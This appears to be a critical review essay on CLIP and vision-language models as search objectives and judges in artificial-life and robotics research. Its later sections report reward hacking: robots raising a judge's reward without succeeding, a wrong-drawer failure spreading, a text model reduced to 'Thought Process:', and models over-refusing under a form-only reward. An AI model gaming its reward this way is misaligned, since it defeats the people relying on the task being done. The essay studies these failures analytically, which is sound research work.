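ASAL's prompt sequences describe a process as a list of moments spaced evenly over the simulation. Kumar and colleagues tried them with neural cellular automata, their most expressive substrate, which they trained by gradient descent. One sequence was "one cell", then "two cells". They write that the resulting rule "inherently enables self-replication", and Sakana AI describes it as letting a cell split in two.

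As with the single prompt "cell division", though, the score doesn't depend on how the second cell arises. It could form out of the background, or the first cell could dissolve and two new ones take its place. A neural cellular automaton can also keep values in its state that don't show in the picture, so in principle a rule could count the steps and draw a second disc at the right one. Watching the frames in between can rule out some of these possibilities, but the objective doesn't score those frames.

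The score is also easy to satisfy at the two moments it does cover. Each simulation starts from a circle of random size and position, which already looks much like one cell. CLIP is poor at counting, so one large cell or a cluster of three might match "two cells" nearly as well as two would.

Kumar and colleagues make their claim for prompt sequences combined with "a constraining substrate". The constraint matters because if hardly any rule in a substrate can turn one cell into two except by division, a rule that matches both prompts probably divides cells. A more expressive substrate allows more ways to get two cells without division, and they ran this experiment in neural cellular automata, the most expressive substrate they had. They left neural cellular automata out of their search for open-ended simulations because they suspected that the substrate was too expressive to yield meaningful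 structure.

Self-replication also requires more than a second copy. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, start from E. F. Moore's 1962 criterion. A pattern surrounded by empty space replicates itself if, for every number *N*, there is a time at which the space contains at least *N* copies. A rule that stops at two cells fails this test. Even endless copying can be trivial, because under some rules each cell's new state is the sum of its neighbours' states modulo a prime number, and every finite pattern multiplies, whatever its structure. John von Neumann, who designed the first self-reproducing automaton, therefore also required that offspring can inherit mutations. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, compare trivial copying to red dye spreading through water. They require at least a bounded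 pattern that changes over time and produces arbitrarily many copies that go through the same changes.

Kumar and colleagues ran their rule from a different initial state, and it went through the sequence again. This is good evidence that the rule responds to what is in the simulated world and has not just memorized one series of pictures. But training had already covered circles of many sizes and positions, so a rule that turns any disc into two discs on schedule would probably pass this test too. Starting from two cells would be more informative, because a rule that makes cells divide should end with four, while a rule that has only learned to finish with two would still produce two.

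Such interventions can change the conclusion. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested all 262,144 relatives of the Game of Life for patterns that multiply. For the 978 rules that passed two rounds of testing, Yin tried to place one multiplying pattern alone on an empty grid. Under 119 rules, patterns multiplied in the full simulation but not in isolation, so the copying had depended on the surroundings. Under 203, the pattern multiplied alone, and deleting a single cell stopped it in at least half the trials, which shows that its structure mattered.

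In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) proves, in an abstract model, that no criterion computed from the observed run alone can determine whether a machine was built from its own description or copied by its environment. By that standard, even a complete video would not be enough. This matters for studying how replication arises, but not for a researcher who only wants something that looks like cell division.

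Sakana AI presents a second prompt sequence as a sign that the method might eventually find long and complex evolutionary histories, but says the method has not done so yet. A longer list of prompts would constrain the search more but still leave the steps between the listed moments unscored.

### Novelty as the objective

ASAL also has two searches that use no prompt. One looks for an open-ended simulation, meaning one that keeps producing new things as it runs:

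θ\* = arg min over θ of E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨ VLM_img(RS^T(θ)), VLM_img(RS^T′(θ)) ⟩ ].

For each sampled time *T*, the program finds the earlier frame most similar to the current one and records their cosine similarity. If a frame has similarities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 with three earlier frames, only the 0.95 counts. A low average means that the simulation keeps producing frames unlike its earlier ones. A simulation that cycles through ten striking pictures therefore scores badly from the second cycle on, because each frame nearly matches an earlier one.

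The other search looks for a diverse set of simulations:

{θ₀\*, …, θₙ\*} = arg min over θ₀, …, θₙ of E_θ,T [ max over θ′ ≠ θ of ⟨ VLM_img(RS^T(θ)), VLM_img(RS^T(θ′)) ⟩ ].

Here the comparison is between different simulations at the same time, and each one should be far from its nearest neighbour in the set.

Both formulas measure novelty in the encoder's embedding, which Kumar and colleagues use as a stand-in for a human observer's perception. Where the two differ, the search optimizes for novelty in the embedding. With CLIP, a creature that drifts across the edge of a wrap-around world may count as novel, while a sixth creature appearing beside five others may not.

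For the open-ended search, Kumar and colleagues ran every relative of the Game of Life from 256 random starting grids, about 67 million simulations, and took 32 frames from the 2,048 steps of each run. Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is a sensible check, because people found the Game of Life interesting for decades before CLIP existed. But it is only one rule, and a random ranking would put it in the top 5 per cent one time in twenty.

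The top 5 per cent also contains about 13,100 rules, so thousands could rank above the Game of Life. Sakana AI calls several of the rules it found more open-ended than Conway's, but its test showed only that their frames were more novel, as measured with CLIP, over 2,048 steps from random starts. Much of the Game of Life's fame comes from gliders, spaceships and working computers that people found or built in it, and a random grid will practically never contain a computer.

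Kumar and colleagues also plotted how simulations move through CLIP's embedding space. A rule selected for novelty in CLIP's embeddings travelled further than the Game of Life, while one selected for novelty in raw pixels settled. Because the first rule was selected for movement in that space, the plot confirms that the selection worked but is weak evidence that a person would find the rule more interesting.

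In an outside comparison, Yin found practically no rank correlation (−0.002) across all the rules between ASAL's open-endedness score and whether a rule let patterns multiply. Yin's labels for whether patterns multiplied came from the first and most permissive stage of testing, and they are noisy. In a longer rerun with the same thresholds, 66 per cent of a sample of rules that had tested negative came out positive. Such errors would make a real correlation look weaker, and a rank correlation of zero doesn't exclude every kind of relationship, so Yin's conclusion that the two properties are independent is too strong. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a search for visual novelty will find replicators.

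Kumar and colleagues ran the diversity search in Lenia and Boids. Their genetic algorithm kept a population of 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 rounds, it added 32 mutated copies and removed the 32 simulations closest to their neighbours. In Lenia, it found many patterns that resemble microscope images of cells. In Boids, it rediscovered flocking and also found groups that snake or circle.

The researchers then repeated the search with the image-only encoder DINOv2 and with raw pixels in place of CLIP. CLIP's set looked slightly more diverse to them than DINOv2's, and both looked clearly better than the set from pixels. Pixels work poorly because moving a creature a short distance changes many of them without making it look like a different creature. The comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 is less certain, since the researchers judged the sets by eye and report no ratings by others.

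They conclude that the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much. That may hold for a diversity search, which only needs pictures to be far apart. It doesn't hold for searches with a prompt, since the kneeling robot learned from only one of four versions of CLIP.

### A model that writes the next prompt

In Baid and colleagues' ASAL++, a person supplies only the starting prompt, and the program runs an ordinary ASAL search for it in Lenia. Gemma-3 then receives a video of the best simulation and writes the prompt for the next search, which starts from the best parameters of the previous one. The researchers used nine starting prompts, including "a caterpillar", "a flower" and "a pepperoni pizza", and ran eight rounds of 2,000 search steps for each.

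They compared two variants, which differ in how much of the past they keep.

| | Evolved Supervised Targets | Evolved Temporal Targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 receives | the latest video and its prompt | the latest video and all prompts so far |
| The search has to match | only the newest prompt | the whole list, in order |
| Average novelty | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Change from first to last round | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

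Novelty here is one minus the cosine similarity between a frame and the most similar earlier frame of the same simulation. The first round is plain ASAL, so the last row compares the new method with ASAL.

Baid and colleagues conclude that the single-target variant increases novelty, while novelty under the other stays about where it began. The evidence for the increase is weak. Novelty rose for seven of the nine starting prompts, but the standard error of 0.004 is based on only nine values, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.019. The difference between the variants is also uncertain. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the single-target variant's average advantage is 0.0075, with a standard error of about 0.004.

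These figures also measure change within one simulation of 256 steps, not change between rounds, so the claim that the single-target variant explores more widely from round to round is based on the pictures. In the run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple glider from the first round had disappeared by the second, and later rounds looked nothing like the earlier ones. Gemma-3 was still shown the last result, but the search was not rewarded for preserving any of it, and the warm start only determined where the search began.

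Keeping the whole list of prompts made the sequences easier to follow. One run went from a microbe to clusters to moving microbes, and its third simulation showed all of these stages in order. But keeping the list also made it harder for anything new to happen. With eight prompts, the newest accounts for only an eighth of the objective, so raising its similarity from 0.20 to 0.28 raises the total by 0.01. Because the prompts are evenly spaced, the time for each also falls from 256 steps in the first round to about 32 in the eighth, and a pattern may not form that quickly. Baid and colleagues observed that successive simulations came to look alike. They suggest giving more weight to a term, already available in ASAL, that rewards each part of a simulation for matching its own prompt better than the others.

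The prompts could also become repetitive. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Baid and colleagues think that showing the model its earlier prompts probably biased it towards similar ones, and that sampling its words more randomly might help. They raised the randomness in a separate experiment, which grew branching "trees of life" from several alternative prompts per round, but still allowed Gemma-3 up to ten attempts to produce a different prompt before moving on.

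In some simulations the pattern vanished. With single targets it often reappeared in later rounds, but with the full list some patterns never came back. This may have been partly because the searches were too short. Longer searches often produced fewer vanishing patterns and better matches, and a search for a caterpillar produced something much more like one with 4,000 steps than with 2,000. A poor match in one round matters more in ASAL++ than in a single search, because Gemma-3 bases the next prompt on what the simulation shows.

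### Exploration or drift

Departing from the starting prompt isn't always a failure. In the variant with the full list, Gemma-3's instructions were to be bold and propose something significantly different from the past. Losing the purple glider may be fine for someone who wants surprises, but not for someone who wants each stage to grow out of the last. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of a car on Picbreeder, which people reached by way of a face, an eye and a frog. This was successful exploration because nobody was trying to keep the face.

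Repeating "fragment" four times or ending with an empty screen serves neither aim. The run that began with "a pepperoni pizza" is harder to classify. Gemma-3's prompts soon moved from pizza to "pulsating bioluminescence", which is new. But Baid and colleagues noticed that the model's prompts generally tended to use words from biology and cellular automata, and they suspect that the training data linked pictures like Lenia's with those subjects. If many starting prompts lead to the same vocabulary, each run can look like exploration while the collection as a whole becomes less varied.

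The single-target variant also has no fixed standard for detecting drift. If the simulation looks more like a glowing microbe than a pizza, and the next prompt describes something like a glowing microbe, the similarity score may rise because the target has moved towards the image. Recording each round's similarity to both the original and newest prompts would show how far the search had drifted, although a person would still have to decide whether the drift was acceptable.

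*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports strong drift even without a search or any request for novelty. One model drew a picture from a text, another described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next text. The loop ran for 100 rounds from 100 varied prompts, at seven levels of randomness. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red room. After about 20 rounds, consecutive descriptions were fairly close, with cosine distances of roughly 0.13 to 0.22, but by the end the distance from the starting prompt was about 0.85 or more.

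The 700 endpoints fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The clustering method will divide almost any data into groups, so the resemblance among pictures with unrelated origins matters more than the number 12. Across other combinations of models, the choice of describing model explained about 14 per cent of the variation in step size, and the choice of image generator only 0.2 per cent. If the same holds for ASAL++, replacing Gemma-3 could change the course of a run more than one would expect, given that Gemma-3 never acts directly on the simulation. But Lenia's rules also limit the pictures, so its endpoints may be less uniform.

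In a setting closer to evolution, Earle and colleagues had the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choose which images to breed, in place of Picbreeder's human visitors and with no target. When the model made every choice, it tended to fill the archive with dozens of minor variations on one form. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random ones made the archive more varied without making the images less recognizable, but adding more randomness did make them less recognizable. Letting the model see one earlier step helped it avoid repeating itself, but showing it ten led it to publish a huge number of nearly identical soda cans. Earle and colleagues suspect that the longer record reinforced the model's earlier goals, much as Gemma-3's list of past prompts may have done.

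ASAL++'s novelty measurement has another weakness, because CLIP both guided the search and scored its novelty. The search maximized similarity to prompts, so it didn't directly optimize the novelty score, but any bias in CLIP affects both. If CLIP responds strongly to colour and weakly to structure, new prompts will mostly change the colours, and those changes will raise the novelty score. Baid and colleagues call for other measures.

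An experiment by Earle and colleagues shows how misleading such a score can be. They gave the model up to 1,000 personalities. To measure the variety of the archive, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also chosen the images, write captions for them. With 1,000 personalities, the captions scored 0.734 for variety, slightly above the 0.730 for the human archive. But 10 to 20 per cent of the images in the archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that people could not interpret, and these patterns scored highest for variety.

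## Using a model that answers questions as the judge

In Baid and colleagues' Lenia runs, a generative model wrote the prompts, but a CLIP score still determined which candidates survived. A generative model can also act as the judge, by rating each candidate, choosing between two, or answering yes or no to whether a candidate has succeeded.

The table compares these formats for one generation of 16 candidates.

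| | Rating | Choice | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 16 | 8 for one round of pairs, 16 with each pair in both orders | 16 |
| Information per answer | a position on a rough scale | which of two is better | pass or fail |
| Ties | common, because models reuse a few round numbers | none with one query; a draw if the two orders disagree | all candidates tie until one passes |
| Order bias | none with one picture per query | often strong | none with one candidate per query |

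Ratings put the candidates in order, apart from ties, so they can replace CLIP scores in CMA-ES. Ranking 16 candidates by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. A genetic algorithm can use far fewer because it only needs the winners of some random pairs as parents.

### Rating: cells that form a cluster

Le, Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *ZapGPT*, used ratings to evolve force fields. They simulated 50 round cells that repel one another in a square box 500 pixels wide. A neural network takes in an embedding of the prompt and outputs a grid of forces that push the cells around for 500 steps. Evolution changes the network's weights.

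The judge, a model from Mistral, receives a picture of the final state and the prompt. It briefly describes the distribution of the dots, then rates from 0.0 to 1.0 how well the image matches the user's goal. The only training prompt was "form a cluster". In each generation, the search made 15 offspring from 5 parents, scored all 20 and kept the best 5, so 50 generations took about 1,000 queries. Le and colleagues ran the search from 30 random seeds for each of three grid sizes, and the ratings rose significantly in all three.

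The researchers also measured the average distance between pairs of cells, which the judge never received. For each grid size, they ran the seeds with the best and worst final ratings 30 times each. The cells ended significantly closer together than they started with the best seeds, while the distance changed little or inconsistently with the worst. For this prompt, high ratings corresponded to real clustering. The check covers only the best and worst of each set of 30 seeds, so it doesn't show how well the ratings order the seeds in between.

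Le and colleagues also claim that the system generalizes. They gave the best network eight new prompts, ran each 30 times, and had the same judge rate the results.

| Prompt | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Distance between cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | 0.073 | fell |
| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | 0.222 | fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | 0.000 | fell |
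| Clustering | 0.920 | 0.047 | fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | 0.035 | rose |
| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | 0.063 | no significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | 0.267 | rose |
| Scattering | 0.767 | 0.218 | rose |

They conclude that the network learned an abstract mapping from language to movement that even covers the opposite of its training prompt. The clustering half of the table supports a weaker version of this claim, since similar sentences have similar embeddings and should produce similar fields, but the scattering half is much less convincing.

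With the scatter prompts, the cells often ended up in several clusters at the edges and corners. Le and colleagues attribute this to the walls of the box, but walls don't force cells into groups, and the cells were already well scattered at their random starting positions. The distance measure can't detect this clustering either. Points placed at random in a box of this size are about 260 pixels apart on average. If the 50 cells split evenly into tight clusters in the four corners, the average rises to about 435 pixels, even though every cell is packed against its neighbours.

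The ratings are inconclusive. "Drift apart from one another" scored 0.927 even though distance did not rise significantly. All four scatter prompts also scored higher than "Bring all agents into a cluster", which is nearly identical to the training prompt.

Evolution never selected the network for its response to "scatter". A fixed field that doesn't gather the cells in the middle may well push them against the walls over 500 steps, and many other unfamiliar prompts might therefore have had the same effect. Two controls would help, but Le and colleagues report neither. One is to run the network on an unrelated prompt such as "bake a cake", and the other is to have the judge rate the starting positions against the scatter prompts.

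The ratings can be coarse, as in the third row of the table, where thirty runs all received exactly 0.95. If six or more of the 20 candidates in a generation tie at the top, the ratings can't determine which five should survive. CLIP scores would rarely tie, though a difference in the third decimal place may not mean much.

Ratings can also vary between identical queries. Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution & Foundation*, asked Google's Gemini to score 25 images at a time from 0 to 1,000. One call gave scores of up to 500, while an identical call gave nearly every image 0 and the best one a single-digit score. They attribute this partly to Gemini's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Their program only had to find the best few images within each call, so the changing scale did less harm than if it had compared scores across calls.

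### Choice: adorable and solemn robots

*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) avoids numerical scales by having the judge compare two candidates. Its soft robots are made of square blocks on a grid of up to seven by seven. Some blocks are rigid or soft, and others expand and contract in a 60-step cycle. Evolution sets both the type of each block and the timing of the moving ones.

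For each comparison, the program arranges four snapshots of each robot in a row and puts one row above the other. It paints both robots red so that the colours of the block types can't affect the choice. It then prompts the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to describe the shapes and how they change, define a term such as "adorably", name its key criterion in one word, and answer "top" or "bottom". The program swaps the rows and repeats the prompt, and it accepts the choice only if the model picks the same robot both times.

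The population had 30 robots and evolved for 50 generations. Each generation needed 30 winners, so a run took at least 3,000 queries. Miyazaki and colleagues ran five trials for each of five terms: "adorably", "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" and "motionlessly".

After 50 generations, two robots' genotypes differed at fewer than 20 positions on average for every term, compared with 33.9 when the program picked winners at random. The judge was therefore consistent enough to steer evolution, but any consistent preference would have this effect, even one unrelated to being adorable.

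The researchers checked whether the robots had evolved towards the term by pairing robots from the first and last generations and having the same judge choose between them with the same prompt. The last generation won more often for every term, but for "adorably" and "solemnly", draws were nearly as common as wins for the last generation. This test can't expose a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If Gemma wrongly rated large robots as adorable, evolution would produce large robots and Gemma would choose them again in the test.

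The comparison with people is more informative. Nine students each replaced the model as judge for one trial of 20 generations, or 600 choices. In the first generation, they saw the same pairs of robots as the model, and the researchers counted how often a student and the model picked the same robot.

| Term | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adorably | 43.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
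| Weirdly | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| Solemnly | 50.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% |

The judge and the students agreed on 145 of the 270 choices, or 53.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement was higher for "weirdly", but it ranged from 43 to 77 per cent across the three trials. No two students judged the same trial, so nobody knows how often people would have agreed with one another. If they would also have agreed only 55 per cent of the time, the judge did about as well as anyone could.

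Miyazaki and colleagues nevertheless found that the students and Gemma evolved robots with similar tendencies. For "weirdly", both evolved bodies that spread wide open. For "solemnly", both evolved nearly square robots that hardly changed shape, although Gemma's were often hollow while the students preferred dense ones. For "adorably", the students favoured animal faces and eyes more clearly than Gemma did. Weak agreement on single choices can produce similar results because a slight shared preference adds up over hundreds of choices. But the researchers judged the similarity by eye and with a map based on Gemma's own descriptions of the robots.

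Different terms also led to similar robots. "Dynamically" produced large opening movements like those for "weirdly", and "motionlessly" produced square bodies like those for "solemnly". Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that the model breaks each term down into internal criteria, some of which are shared between terms. A simpler possibility is that the judge mostly responded to how much the robot moved. The students' robots for "solemnly" also kept nearly still, so treating solemnity as stillness isn't necessarily a mistake. But distinguishing solemn robots from merely motionless ones would require a more specific prompt.

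Other judges also make little use of the criterion in the question. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected pictures that computer-vision papers use to compare methods and asked judges which was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. When they replaced the question with "Which output is better overall?", six judges kept 86 to 97 per cent of their accuracy. A judge that agrees well with people may therefore be rating overall quality rather than the named criterion. In Miyazaki's experiment, however, the term clearly mattered, since "weirdly" and "solemnly" produced very different robots.

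### Order bias

Miyazaki's program queries the judge twice because generative judges often favour images in a particular position. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, measured how this bias affects the selected image. For each of 300 prompts, the judge picked the best of three or four images, and Seo repeated the query with the images in three different orders. A small judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, picked the first image in 49 per cent of its calls, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. Reordering the images changed its choice for 60 per cent of the prompts. People had rated the images on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's choices averaged 0.77, compared with 0.73 for random choices and 0.93 for the best available. Picking the image with the highest CLIP similarity, which doesn't depend on order, worked better than using this judge.

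Stronger models are less swayed by the order of the options, but it still affects them. Vu and colleagues rotated the options in every question, and their six judges chose the same picture in every rotation on 20 to 65 per cent of questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most consistent. Position bias can persist even with only two images. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.3 per cent of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2 per cent when it was on the right.

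In an evolutionary search, randomly shuffling the order of the candidates turns the judge's position bias into noise, which slows selection but doesn't push it in a particular direction. A fixed order is worse. If the program always showed the parent first, a judge that favours the first position would help parents survive against better offspring.

Asking in both orders removes more of the noise but takes more queries. Suppose a judge chooses the top row regardless of content for 60 per cent of pairs and decides by content for the other 40 per cent. When each pair is shown in both orders, the first group all end in draws, so every accepted choice depends on content and takes an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 queries. The method is less effective at filtering out random guesses, because a judge that answers at random will pick the same candidate twice in half of all cases.

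Whether the filter is worth using depends on the judge. Seo's small judge beat random choice by 0.141 when it chose the same image in all three orders, but did slightly worse than random when it didn't. A larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, had almost no position bias and outperformed CLIP, and the same filter mostly discarded good decisions from it. Seo concludes that such a filter needs retesting whenever the judge changes. In evolution, discarding a pair wastes little beyond the queries used to judge it, since the program can draw another.

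### Sculpting a chicken by tournament

Banarse and colleagues replaced the artist in an evolutionary art system with Gemini. The system breeds 3D forms from a grammar of horns, ribs and spheres, and traditionally a person picks the parents from 16 forms on the screen. At first the researchers showed Gemini between 2 and 12 images at once and asked for the best. It favoured the early images and seemed to overlook some later ones completely. They tried six ways of arranging the prompt and images, but the bias remained with more than two images, so they switched to pairs.

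In each generation, Gemini compares eight random pairs. The eight winners survive, and each gets one mutated copy. A run of 200 generations takes 1,600 comparisons and three hours, and costs about $24. Gemini accounts for $16 of that, or one cent per comparison. At that price, one comparison for every picture scored in the caterpillar search would cost about $1,600.

The prompt instructs Gemini to pick the image that looks most like the target, for example "a chicken", or shows promise of evolving into it. It also gives the current generation and the number still to come. CLIP has no equivalent of this instruction. With Gemini, the search could favour a compact body early on, long before anything looks like a bird, and a red comb later. Nobody tested how well Gemini can predict which forms have potential, and the images it considers promising may lead nowhere.

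Some runs got stuck. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a delicate glassy shell, evolution quickly produced spiky round forms like sea urchins and then had trouble moving on. Banarse and colleagues think the spikes matched Gemini's bias toward "cellular detail". In other runs the search settled on tight spirals like ammonites, which the grammar produces easily but which couldn't develop legs or heads. These forms shared features with the target, so they weren't fooling images. But comparing one sea urchin with another rewards the better sea urchin, which kept the search on the same form.

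To restore variety, every 20 generations the program decides two of the eight comparisons by visual complexity instead of Gemini's choice, but the traps persisted. Starting from a simple stack of spheres worked better than starting from a complex form, where useful mutations were hard to see.

The published run for the diatom got past the sea-urchin stage, and the researchers also count a chicken and several fly heads as successes. They judged these by eye, knowing the target. The description of the final chickens as "unmistakably chicken-like" comes from a Gemini-generated summary of the run.

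### Verdict: reward without success

A yes-or-no verdict suits tasks with a clear end point, and most of the evidence comes from robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a nut on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received frames of the attempt so far and answered 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. The controller learned from these answers alone, through reinforcement learning. Over five runs, the reward from the judge rose while true success stayed at zero.

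The judge's error rates on recorded demonstrations help explain this. It answered yes to 5.3 per cent of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but to only 0.6 per cent of those in which it was. Almost the only way to earn reward was therefore to find situations that the judge got wrong. The researchers queried the judge at every step here to make the effect easy to see. In their main experiments they queried it once, at the end of each attempt, and the same judge then led to some success on some tasks.

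*SOLE-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward. These models failed mainly because the robot found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task.

True success can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model built to score robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the simulator supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer rate.

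Their explanation also applies to other searches. One common form of reinforcement learning keeps the controller close to its starting behaviour, with a strength set by β. The ideal result multiplies the starting frequency of each outcome by exp(score / β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. The robot began with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures, most of which made little progress. Suppose successes and wrong drawers both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.4. Successes and wrong drawers then each become e (about 2.7) times as common relative to the other failures. After rescaling, successes make up about 30 per cent, wrong drawers 25 per cent and other failures 45 per cent. An error can therefore spread without scoring higher than a success, as long as it scores higher than most of the outcomes it replaces.

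Researchers can easily overlook this if they check only the success rate and the judge's overall accuracy. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The easy failures raised the average. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that as training removes easy failures, the remaining ones can become harder for a fixed judge to detect.

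A model's verdicts can be wrong even before any optimization. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, with 0.5 as chance. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts really fit together. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning the researchers studied tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded. Whether a simulated cell has divided or only narrowed in the middle is a similarly fine distinction, so a verdict on "cell division" could also be biased toward success.

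*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews unreliable judges, points out that a search can only exploit an error it can reach. In one of its examples, a judge of written answers accepted phrases that only introduce reasoning, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A simulation can't produce that phrase unless it can draw legible text. The equivalent risk for Lenia would be a pattern that Lenia can form and that the judge mistakes for the target.

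Verdicts also give a search little guidance at the start. If none of the 16 candidates passes, all are tied and selection is random. One remedy is to start with a more gradual score that takes less compute, and ask for a verdict only on promising candidates. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reduces the number of calls to the judge by filtering out attempts that deviate widely from expert behaviour. A search in Lenia could similarly filter out blank screens before calling the judge.

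### Tuning the question

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false positives by rewriting the question. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations of the task (three in the simulated experiments). The program cuts each recording after every step to make many clips, each labeled by whether the task is complete at that point. Tuning then repeats the following loop 100 times.

1. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and a few clips that the judge got wrong.
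2. It proposes a new instruction.
3. The judge labels the clips using the new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves the objective, which is the true negative rate plus 0.01 times the true positive rate.

The true negative rate is the share of incomplete attempts that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of successes that it accepts. The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives far more important than accepting successes.

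For a task in which the robot puts a can into its container, the original instruction accepted all successes but also 26.1 per cent of incomplete attempts, for an objective of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The tuned instruction accepted 68.8 per cent of successes and no incomplete attempts, for an objective of about 1.007. That is barely higher than the score of exactly 1 for a useless instruction that makes the judge answer 0 every time. The researchers found that tuning rarely recovered once it had reached this useless solution, so they ran it ten times with two sizes of rewriting model and kept the best result.

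The tuned judges were still poor at recognizing success. On the nut-and-peg task, where judging had failed so badly, they now accepted 14.9 per cent of successes, and on a similar task with a square nut only 6.7 per cent. They accepted no incomplete attempts on either task, which matters because accepting failures can teach a robot the wrong behaviour, whereas missing many successes slows learning. Gumbsch and colleagues still found that robots learned better from the tuned judges than from the untuned ones. Success rates on four simulated tasks improved by up to 40 per cent, and on one task they came close to the level reached with true rewards. On a physical robot that put a lid on a pot, the tuned judge worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

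The zero false positives were measured on the same few demonstrations that the program used for tuning, so the rate may be higher on new behaviour. Expert recordings also contain only failures that precede success, not the strange situations that an optimizer finds.

Some of the tuned instructions no longer matched the task. In one task, the robot has to close a box with its cover, but under one tuned instruction it counts as success if the gripper has lifted the box off the table with a green dot visible on top. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red. The researchers suggest that such wording fits what the model detects in the images. They got similar success rates from different tuned instructions, so some odd descriptions work in practice. But the instruction is another proxy objective, so someone should read it before using it.

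A further difficulty in searching for new forms of artificial life is that no recording of a successful result exists yet. Hand-labelled results from an earlier search could be used instead if some of them match the prompt.

### What the stated reasons are worth

In their evolutionary studies, Banarse et al. and Miyazaki et al. both ask the judge to explain its choice before giving it, arguing that this makes the choice more reliable. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges across languages, also asks for a rationale in its prompt and cites earlier evidence that this helps. Neither evolutionary study reports running the same search without explanations.

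Gumbsch and colleagues compared judges with and without explanations on two tasks, and their robots learned less well from the judge that described its reasoning. They suspect that longer texts make the task harder for the model. Leaving out the explanation and using only five frames also made the judge about ten times as fast. In the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, more reasoning didn't reduce the bias towards success, and wrong answers tended to have longer explanations than right ones. Whether explanations help seems to depend on the model and the task, and a researcher can find out by trying both versions on a few dozen labelled examples.

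An explanation can also mention things that the picture doesn't contain. In Miyazaki's study, the model gave "abruptness" as the criterion for 17 per cent of its choices about "weirdly", and "gradualism" for 17 per cent of those about "solemnly". The researchers caution that four snapshots may not fully capture the difference between abrupt and gradual movement. The most common criterion for "weirdly" was "disjunction", although the prompt states that the object never splits. The word may refer to the slits in many of the robots, or the model may have produced it because it fits the word "weird".

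The explanations are still useful for finding problems. If the log repeatedly lists "cellular detail" as a strength while the population fills with sea urchins, the researcher has a hypothesis about what the search is rewarding. To test it, they could edit a picture to remove the feature and see whether the judge's choice changes.

### Whether larger models help

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the size of the model in training, rather than the size of the judge, affects the exploitation of rewards. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then classified the trained models'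 answers by whether they exploited the reward.

| Size of the trained model | Form only | Form and keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

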